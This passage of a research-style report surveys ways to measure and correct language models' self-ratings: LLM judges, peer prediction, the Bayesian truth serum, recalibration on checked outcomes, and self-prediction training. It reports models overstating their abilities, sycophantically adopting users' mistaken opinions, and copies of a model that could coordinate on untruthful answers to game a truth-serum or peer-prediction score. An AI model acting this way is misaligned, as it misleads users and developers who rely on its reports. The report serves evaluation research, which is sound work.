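independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten verdicts are worth 1.8 and even a million are worth less than two. On the set in which half the responses were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

A statistical model that treats a judge's ten verdicts on the same response as independent overestimates the judge's accuracy. Most responses get either no acceptances or ten, which would be very unlikely if an unreliable judge decided afresh each time, so the model's estimates of the judge's error rates are low. Zhang and Martinez added the judge's two error rates, for accepting incorrect responses and rejecting correct ones. The model underestimated this sum in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt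 and question set, typically by 0.31.

Their alternative, the beta-binomial model, gives each response its own probability of acceptance. A response that fools the judge may have a 95% chance of acceptance every time, so ten acceptances no longer prove that the judge is accurate. The model estimates ρ along with the error rates, which requires at least five verdicts per response. Its typical error in the total was 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the independent model. Its uncertainty estimates were also more accurate. On the balanced set, about 90% of its 95% intervals contained the true rate of accepting incorrect responses, while none of the independent model's did.

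### When the judge is systematically wrong

The beta-binomial model corrects for repetition but still requires the judge to accept correct responses more often than incorrect ones. Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge that did the opposite, accepting 70% of the incorrect responses and only 40% of the correct ones, as might happen if it rates fluent mistakes above awkward but correct work. Of 500 simulated responses, 30% were correct.

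Without labels, the beta-binomial model estimated that about 60% of responses were correct on average. Its AUROC for ranking individual responses was 0.27, so it usually rated incorrect responses above correct ones. This is the second solution from the three-model example, in which correct and incorrect are swapped. No number of verdicts from the judge can rule it out.

The researchers then revealed the correct labels for 50 randomly chosen responses. The estimated share of correct responses became approximately right on average, its typical error fell from 38 points to 6, and AUROC rose to 0.72. The labels help because even a reliably wrong judge is informative once it is known to be wrong. Using the 50 labels alone gave almost the same typical error for the share, so the other 450 responses and their verdicts mainly helped to rank individual responses.

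Results with real judges were less encouraging. In seven of the 42 settings, the judge accepted incorrect responses more often than correct ones. All seven occurred on the harder set, when the judge had no reference answer. Labelling 10% of the responses reduced the error in the estimated share from 27 points to 4, but AUROC rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. That set had just 100 responses, about a quarter of them correct, so the labels included only two or three correct responses from which to learn how the judge behaves. The researchers had also chosen the labelled responses in proportion to the true shares, which made the estimated share look more accurate than it would have with a random sample.

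Labels can't make up for a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When the two acceptance rates differed by less than 0.2, including cases where the judge was systematically wrong, the average AUROC without labels was 0.48. When they differed by more than 0.8, it was 0.96. It is therefore worth marking a small random sample first, even if the rest will remain unmarked, to check whether the judge's verdicts are worth using.

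### Peer prediction

All these methods use the answers as given. Economists have also tried to improve the answers by paying respondents in ways that reward honesty even though nobody can check the truth. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this rewards guessing what others will say. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the exact species.

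Peer prediction scores respondents on how well their reports predict other people's answers. Each respondent reports only an opinion, such as whether a solution is correct. The organiser works out what this opinion implies about the next respondent's answer and scores that forecast against the answer the next respondent gives.

Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and each respondent recognises whether a solution is correct 80% of the time. If you think a solution is correct, there is an 80% chance that you are right, so the chance that another respondent also says "correct" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If you think it is incorrect, that chance is 32%. The organiser therefore treats your "correct" as a forecast of 68% and your "incorrect" as a forecast of 32%, and penalises you by the Brier score of that forecast.

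If you think the solution is correct, your average penalty is 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for saying "incorrect". Honesty gives the lower penalty because a Brier score is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, and only your honest answer produces that forecast. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium: nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "correct", each respondent's penalty is only (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, which is lower than the penalty for honest respondents. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann describes, people who played such a game repeatedly soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. A control group with a fixed payment was more honest. Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know how common correct solutions are and how reliable the respondents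 are, which is often what the organiser wants to find out.

### The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, gets this missing information from the respondents. It asks each of them two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? The score has two parts:

information score = ln(share who gave your answer / average predicted share for it)

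prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

The average in the first formula is a geometric mean. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. If everybody predicts that half of the respondents will say yes, but 60% do, a yes gets an information score of ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18 and a no gets ln(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22. The serum thus rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives them.

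Honest answers score higher on average because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In the example with the solutions, a respondent who thinks the solution is correct expects 68% of the others to agree. Those who think it is incorrect expect only 32% to say "correct", which lowers the average prediction. The first respondent should therefore expect "correct" to be more common than the group predicts. In a large group where all the others are honest, saying "correct" gives this respondent an average information score of +0.13, and saying "incorrect" gives −0.43.

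The surprisingly popular rule uses the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to pay people. It picks the answer that is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents say "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the group's average prediction was 75%. "No" got 40% of the answers, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule correctly picks "no". People who know that the capital is Canberra also know that many others will get it wrong, so they answer "no" but predict many "yes" answers. The rule fails when nobody knows the right answer, because then nobody predicts the mistake.

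### What changes when the respondents are copies

These schemes assume that respondents start with the same general expectations and that each then receives separate evidence about the question. Copies of one model meet the first condition better than any group of people could, but they fail the second. They learned from the same training data and read the same prompt, so their answers differ only because of random sampling.

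To make the responses independent, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treat each one as a random draw from the model's own belief. But the score then rewards a response for reporting what the model believes, whether or not it is true. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a response that says Canberra earns nothing.

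The researchers prove that a large group of copies can't increase its average information score by agreeing on a common rule for answering. But on yes-or-no questions, a group in which every copy says the opposite of what it believes scores as high as an honest group. And if all copies give the same answer and predict this with certainty, every score is zero, so the copies have no incentive to change. Plain peer prediction would be more vulnerable, since copies of one model might all settle on "always say correct" without communicating.

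### Trials on people and language models

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes of this kind and found only sparse, weak evidence that they work. Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the score. Telling people this does make them more honest, but it might work just as well with no scoring scheme behind it.

Two of the experiments come close to self-ratings of ability. Baillon and colleagues asked people about their own health, well-being and knowledge of languages. Promising people that honesty would pay, together with using truth-serum payments, didn't change their answers. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, including some that did not exist. Under the truth serum, people claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones. The invented items work as a small answer key, because any claim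 to know them is false. Invented items would also be easy to try on language models.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. In their review of earlier work, Mytsyk and colleagues report that Goel found surprisingly likely responses to be more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to evaluate and train models without labels, scoring an answer by how well it helps one model predict another. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify their shared misconceptions.

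Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train SmolLM3-3B, a small model, against sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. They sampled 64 responses from the model to each true-or-false question. Each response gave an answer and a predicted percentage, and the training made responses with high truth-serum scores more likely, without an answer key.

After the training, the model changed 4% of its answers when the user stated an opinion, down from 23%. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The test had only 100 questions, but a gain of 13 points is unlikely to be chance. The researchers trained each version only once, so it is less certain that another training run would achieve the same result.

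It is also unclear why the training worked. The improvement disappeared without the prediction score. But a related scheme that uses no predictions and gives a higher reward for matching on a rare answer also reduced sycophancy, while two variants of the truth serum without this extra reward did not. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers caused the improvement. The prompt also departed from the theory, because the model had to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", but the score compared this prediction with the model's own 64 responses.

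None of these trials asked a language model to rate its own ability. Neither did the experiments with FUSE, the consistency ratio and the beta-binomial model, which all concerned the correctness of particular answers or labels. Success on those tasks may not carry over to self-ratings, because a truth serum rewards respondents for reporting what they believe. A truth serum could help if models know their limits but overstate their abilities to please users. But if a model sincerely expects to solve 90% of its tasks and solves 60%, an honest report is still 30 percentage points too high.

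Peers might help such a model more if they were asked about the model instead of about themselves. Researchers could ask a varied panel of models to predict whether a named model will solve a task, and what share of the panel will answer yes. If only a few panel members detected a trap in the task, the surprisingly popular rule might pick out their answer. To test this, researchers would have to use tasks with known answers, hide the answers until the panel had replied, and check whether the panel predicted success better than the model's own estimate did.

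## Correcting a self-rating with the model's own record

A developer who can check some of a model's results can use them to correct the model's later estimates of its own abilities, without data from other models. The developer then does not have to assume that a new model errs in the same way as older ones. But the record takes time to build, and it covers only the kinds of task the model has already tried.

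### Recalibrating on checked outcomes

The easiest correction is to collect the model's estimates for a few dozen tasks, check how many it solves, and shift its later estimates by the difference.

As with corrections from other models, it is safer to shift the log-odds than to subtract percentage points. The usual formula, called Platt scaling, is

corrected estimate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))))),

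where p is the model's estimate. Changing α moves all the estimates up or down, and changing β spreads them out or squeezes them together. With α = 0 and β = 1, they stay as they are.

Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and an 80% chance for each of another 50. It solves 35 of the first group and 25 of the second. The values that fit these results are α = −0.75 and β = 0.54, which turn 95% into 70% and 80% into 50%. The formula also corrects estimates that aren't in the record, so 99% becomes 85% and 60% becomes 37%.

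Even 100 results give only a rough estimate of β, with a 95% range in this example from about 0 to 1.1. A β of 0 would mean the estimates don't help predict which tasks will succeed, and a β of 1 would mean they only need a shift. With a short record, a developer should therefore fix β at 1, or at a value learned from other models, and fit only α. Here, fixing β at 1 gives α = −1.7, which lowers an estimate of 95% to 78% and an estimate of 80% to 42%.

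### How many results to check

If a model's true success rate is s and the developer checks n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n).

If a model's true success rate is 60%, its measured rate on 25 tasks will usually fall between 41% and 79%, a margin of 19 points either way. The margin shrinks to about 10 points with 100 tasks and 5 with 400.

Even a small record can be as precise as a prediction based on other models' results. In the earlier shrinkage example, predicting a new model's score from other models' scores and one self-estimate gave a typical error of 8.3 points. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, about 35 checked tasks give the same precision. With only 25 checked tasks, the typical error is 9.8 points, but the developer can reduce it to 6.3 by averaging their result with the earlier prediction and giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

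These figures assume that the checked tasks are a random sample and unrelated to one another. If success on any two tasks from the same software project correlates at 0.2, then 25 tasks from that project provide about as much information as four unrelated ones. A sample of results that users happened to complain about would be even worse, because most of them would be failures.

The margin of error also grows when only some of the estimates matter. A developer who hands over only tasks with an estimate above 90% needs to know the success rate for those tasks. If 20 of 100 checked tasks are in that group, the margin of error for the group is about 20 points.

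### Tasks that combine several subjects

Records usually cover one subject at a time, but many tasks require several. If a model solves 70% of the problems in each of two subjects, and its errors in them are independent, it will solve only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the tasks that require both.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models allow for this, using 16 models and eight domains, including arithmetic, factual knowledge and social reasoning. In one experiment, the models stated how confident they were of solving each of 112 tasks that combined two domains. Every model averaged above 73% confidence but solved fewer than 54% of the tasks, so each overestimated itself by at least 19 percentage points.

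Wang measures the failure as the average prediction error on combined tasks minus the average error on one of the two domains alone. This difference ranged from 0.43 to 0.76, which makes the failure look even larger. It is hard to interpret, though, because it ignores the direction of each error. If a task counts only as solved or failed, a model that correctly gives itself a 50% chance is off by 50 points every time. The gap between average confidence and average success is clearer evidence.

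A developer with a record for each domain could multiply the success rates, as in the example above. But errors in two domains may not be independent, so it would be better to check some combined tasks as well.

### Showing a model its own scores

Instead of correcting a model's estimates, a developer could show the model its record and let it decide which tasks to attempt. Wang tested this on 597 tasks. Each had two parts from different domains, and the model could answer a part itself, use a tool or pass it on. There were four conditions:

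- The model received no information about its record.
- The model saw its own scores from an earlier test of 5,000 questions.
- The model saw its scores and an instruction to act on them.
- An outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model could answer.

The main measure was the rate of confident failures, the share of parts in the model's weak domains that it chose to answer itself and got wrong. In the next table, this rate is an average over all 16 models. The other two columns cover 11 models, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

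| Condition | Confident failures | Parts the model answered itself | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores and instruction | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| Outside control | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

Showing models their scores did not significantly change the rate of confident failures. The instruction significantly reduced it, although the paper's abstract states that only outside control worked. But the last column suggests that the instruction mainly made the models more cautious. They skipped more parts without becoming much better at choosing which ones to skip.

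Some models in the contract experiment did become more selective after seeing their own failures. That may be because they saw the actual tasks and results, and lost money each time they failed, while the models in this study saw only a score for each domain.

### How much outside control helps

The fall from 0.600 to 0.143 is less impressive than it looks, because the control removes the same parts that the rate of confident failures counts, those in the model's weak domains. Wang defined a domain as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median across the eight domains. A perfectly enforced control would bring the rate to zero even if the "weak" domains had been picked at random. The rate did fall to zero in a separate comparison of ways to choose which parts to pass on.

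The same problem affects the comparison with confidence-based methods. When the models passed on the same number of parts but chose those with the lowest confidence, the rate of confident failures was still 32%. But that method also removed likely failures in the strong domains, and this measure doesn't count those removals.

Recalibrating the confidence estimates beforehand made little difference, with a rate of 30%. This is expected, because when the number of parts to pass on is fixed, a correction that keeps the order of the estimates selects the same parts. Recalibration helps when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as a 70% chance of success.

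Accuracy on the parts that the models kept is a fairer test of the control, because it wouldn't improve if the program picked domains at random. It rose from 36% to 46%, so the record helped identify tasks that the models could do.

Someone also has to do the work that the model passes on. With a perfect helper, overall success would have risen from 43% to 75%, but people and tools got only 50% right in a sample of 540 parts that had been passed on. With a helper of that quality, Wang estimates that success would rise from 37% to 47%. Most of this gain would occur because the helper is right more often than the models. Passing on the same number of parts at random would raise success to about 44%, so choosing the weak domains adds only about 4 points.

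The size of the effect is also uncertain. The reduction in confident failures is 76% in the main text but 53% to 61% in an appendix, where it depends on how a weak domain is defined. About 28% of the results in one part of the data were missing because of technical failures, and counting them as wrong answers lowers the reduction to about 55%.

It still seems sensible to use a rule outside the model that draws on the record, since the models made so little use of it. Such a rule needs many questions in every domain. The earlier test had 625 per domain, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With only 25, many domains could fall on the wrong side of the median by chance.

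### Training a model to predict its accuracy

A developer can also use the record to train a model to estimate its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering a question, each model had to predict its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the correct option. The training used about 10,000 marked science questions, or more than 100,000 in the other two subjects.

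The researchers trained a probe and a small set of additional weights, which they used only for the estimate. The original model still gave the answers, so training couldn't change the behaviour that the estimate was supposed to predict. Training did change that behaviour when Blandfort and Pawar finetuned models on the models' own records.

On topics left out of the training, the average correlation between estimates and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Not all of this increase is due to better self-knowledge, because the models stated a percentage in words before the training, while the researchers read the estimate from the probe afterwards. Training a probe on the unchanged models would show how much of the information they already contained.

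### Accuracy near the record, consistency elsewhere

Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained estimates were tracking. They compared them with the models' accuracy and with their output consistency, which they calculated from the probabilities of the answer options:

consistency = 1 − H / ln(M), with H = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ),

where M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

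Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.94 to one wrong option and 0.02 to each of the other three, including the right one. The entropy is 0.29, and ln(4) is 1.39, so the consistency is 1 − 0.29/1.39 = 0.79. The model's accuracy is 0.02. If the favoured option had been right, the consistency would still have been 0.79, but the accuracy would have been 0.94.

On the science and medical questions, the trained estimates followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its success on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

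On arithmetic, the same model's estimates correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, likely because the test questions were very similar to the training questions. The test used easy multiplications, and the training had included harder multiplications and easy additions and subtractions. When arithmetic-trained models were tested on science and medicine, their estimates followed consistency again. Estimates for individual questions were also closer to consistency when the questions were less similar to the training data.

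The two abilities also developed at different times. In science and medicine, the models' estimates tracked consistency early in training. Later they tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later ability to that of an outside observer who has learned where the model usually fails by watching it answer many questions.

Relying on consistency is defensible, because a model that strongly favours a false answer has no obvious way to detect the error. Suppose that, in cases with the probabilities above, the favoured option is right 80% of the time. A model that can't tell when the favoured option is wrong should estimate its accuracy at 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 76% in every case. Its estimates would be well calibrated, but they wouldn't identify the 20% of cases where it is confidently wrong.

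For tasks unlike those in the record, this kind of training therefore has little advantage over asking the model the same question repeatedly, except that it takes less compute. These results come from small models that answered without reasoning. Larger models that check their work might notice more of their errors.

### Reinforcement learning on self-prediction

A model's record can include how it behaves as well as whether its answers were right. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 then answered wrongly in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, though both had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

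To score the predictions, the researchers compared them with a very simple use of the record. If a model changes its answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. They therefore defined

skill = score of the model's predictions − score of always giving the most common or average result.

A positive skill means that the predictions add information beyond the model's overall rate. The best of 18 untrained models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

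No model could reach 1, though Zeng and colleagues call that the maximum and describe this result as far from it. When a question asks for a probability, the score is 1 minus the squared error. Always giving the average result scores at least 0.75, so skill on such a question can't exceed 0.25. Similar limits apply to the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the highest possible average skill across all the questions is roughly 0.5.

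One of the nine tasks resembles an ordinary self-estimate. The model sees a question and states the probability that it would answer correctly, but the prompt also contains the correct answer, so the model only has to judge whether it would have given that answer. Including the answer seems to make little difference. When the researchers hid it, the average score of six models, before subtracting the baseline, fell from 0.789 to 0.759.

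The researchers then trained three models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it examples to copy. They used about 100 datasets that did not overlap with the test, and rewarded predictions that matched the model's measured behaviour. Average skill rose in all three models. In one of them, training on one kind of question often improved answers to other kinds. Ordinary finetuning on the same data did not transfer reliably.

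Training the models to predict how a judge would score their conduct in multi-turn conversations transferred less well to the main test. It improved Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but made Qwen3-8B worse.

The gains don't necessarily come from better access to the model's own workings. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did, although GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B showed an advantage in predicting themselves on one task. Training the strongest available model to predict all the others may sometimes give better forecasts.

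Most of the training used results measured before it began, so the models could have learned to predict their old behaviour instead of their current behaviour. Zeng and colleagues checked this by remeasuring the behaviour repeatedly during training, which made no significant difference. But these models changed only slightly, and larger changes would need a new check.

### Learning to predict a judge's score

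When tasks have no answer key, another model's scores can replace checked outcomes. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained two small models to predict how GPT-5.4 would score their answers to open-ended questions. After each answer, the model predicted scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The training alternated between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that the judge scored highly and for accurate predictions of the scores. In the second, the researchers replaced the model's predictions with the judge's actual scores and trained the model on those numbers alone, leaving the rest of the answer out of the training. They measured accuracy as

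agreement = (1 − average error / 9)².

Before the training, Qwen3-4B-Base was shown a few examples of the format and reached an agreement of 0.63 on one set of questions, which corresponds to an average error of about 1.8 points. After the training, agreement rose to 0.73 and the average error fell to about 1.3 points. The training used only 160 different questions, while a comparison method without the second step used about 5,000 and reached an agreement of 0.68.

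Zhang and colleagues conclude that the untrained model already had most of the ability. It did better than random guessing, but so would a model that always named the judge's most typical scores, regardless of its own answers. In fact, the untrained model was most accurate for average scores and got worse towards both ends of the scale. The trained model was accurate across the whole range, which is better evidence that it could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

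This kind of training gives self-ratings a fixed unit. A 7 for helpfulness now means that GPT-5.4 would give the answer a 7, which anyone with access to GPT-5.4 can check. But the model has learned GPT-5.4's standard, so a perfect prediction reproduces all of GPT-5.4's mistakes. If GPT-5.4 gives fluent but wrong answers an 8, the model should learn to predict an 8 for them.

To check whether the model had learned only one judge's standard, the researchers compared the same predictions with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agreement had also risen for these judges, from 0.59 to 0.67 for Claude and from 0.65 to 0.71 for Gemini, so the model had learned something that the three judges share. Claude was the strictest, giving the trained model's answers an average of about 5.4 across helpfulness, correctness and coherence, compared with about 6.3 from GPT-5.4 and 6.5 from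 Gemini.

All three judges were language models, so these results don't establish that people would agree. The judges may all be lenient in a way that only human scores can reveal, as the models in the payments study were. A developer could measure this leniency by having experts mark a small sample of answers. If the gaps between the experts' and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 marked answers are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.4 points.

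### When a record stops applying

All these corrections assume that the model still works as it did when the developer made the record. A new model version, a different prompt, new tools or another setting can break this assumption. Wang repeated 100 of the agent tasks with five models, using more random word choice. Without outside control, the rate of confident failures fell in all five, and in Mistral Large it fell from 0.91 to 0.26. The smaller set of tasks may explain some of the difference, but a record made at one setting is a risky guide to another.

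Small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the old version solved 60 of 100 checked tasks, and the developer checks 25 tasks with the new one. The success rates would have to differ by about 21 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise because neither version gets a harder set.

Changes in the tasks can be just as harmful. The trained estimates of Yax and colleagues became less reliable on unfamiliar topics, and a user could not have detected this from the estimates alone. The researchers did find a simple warning sign in how little a new question resembles the training questions. A developer could use it to set aside unfamiliar tasks and check more of their results.

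A record can also stop growing because of how the developer uses it. If a rule sends every chemistry task to a human, the model produces no more chemistry results, and nobody will notice when a later version becomes good at chemistry. To prevent this, the developer can let the model attempt a small random share of the chemistry tasks where failure would do no harm.

Some outcomes also arrive too late to help correct a model's self-rating. If it takes a year to find out whether a forecast or a business plan was right, the developer has probably replaced the model by then, and the results are evidence about the new model's predecessor.
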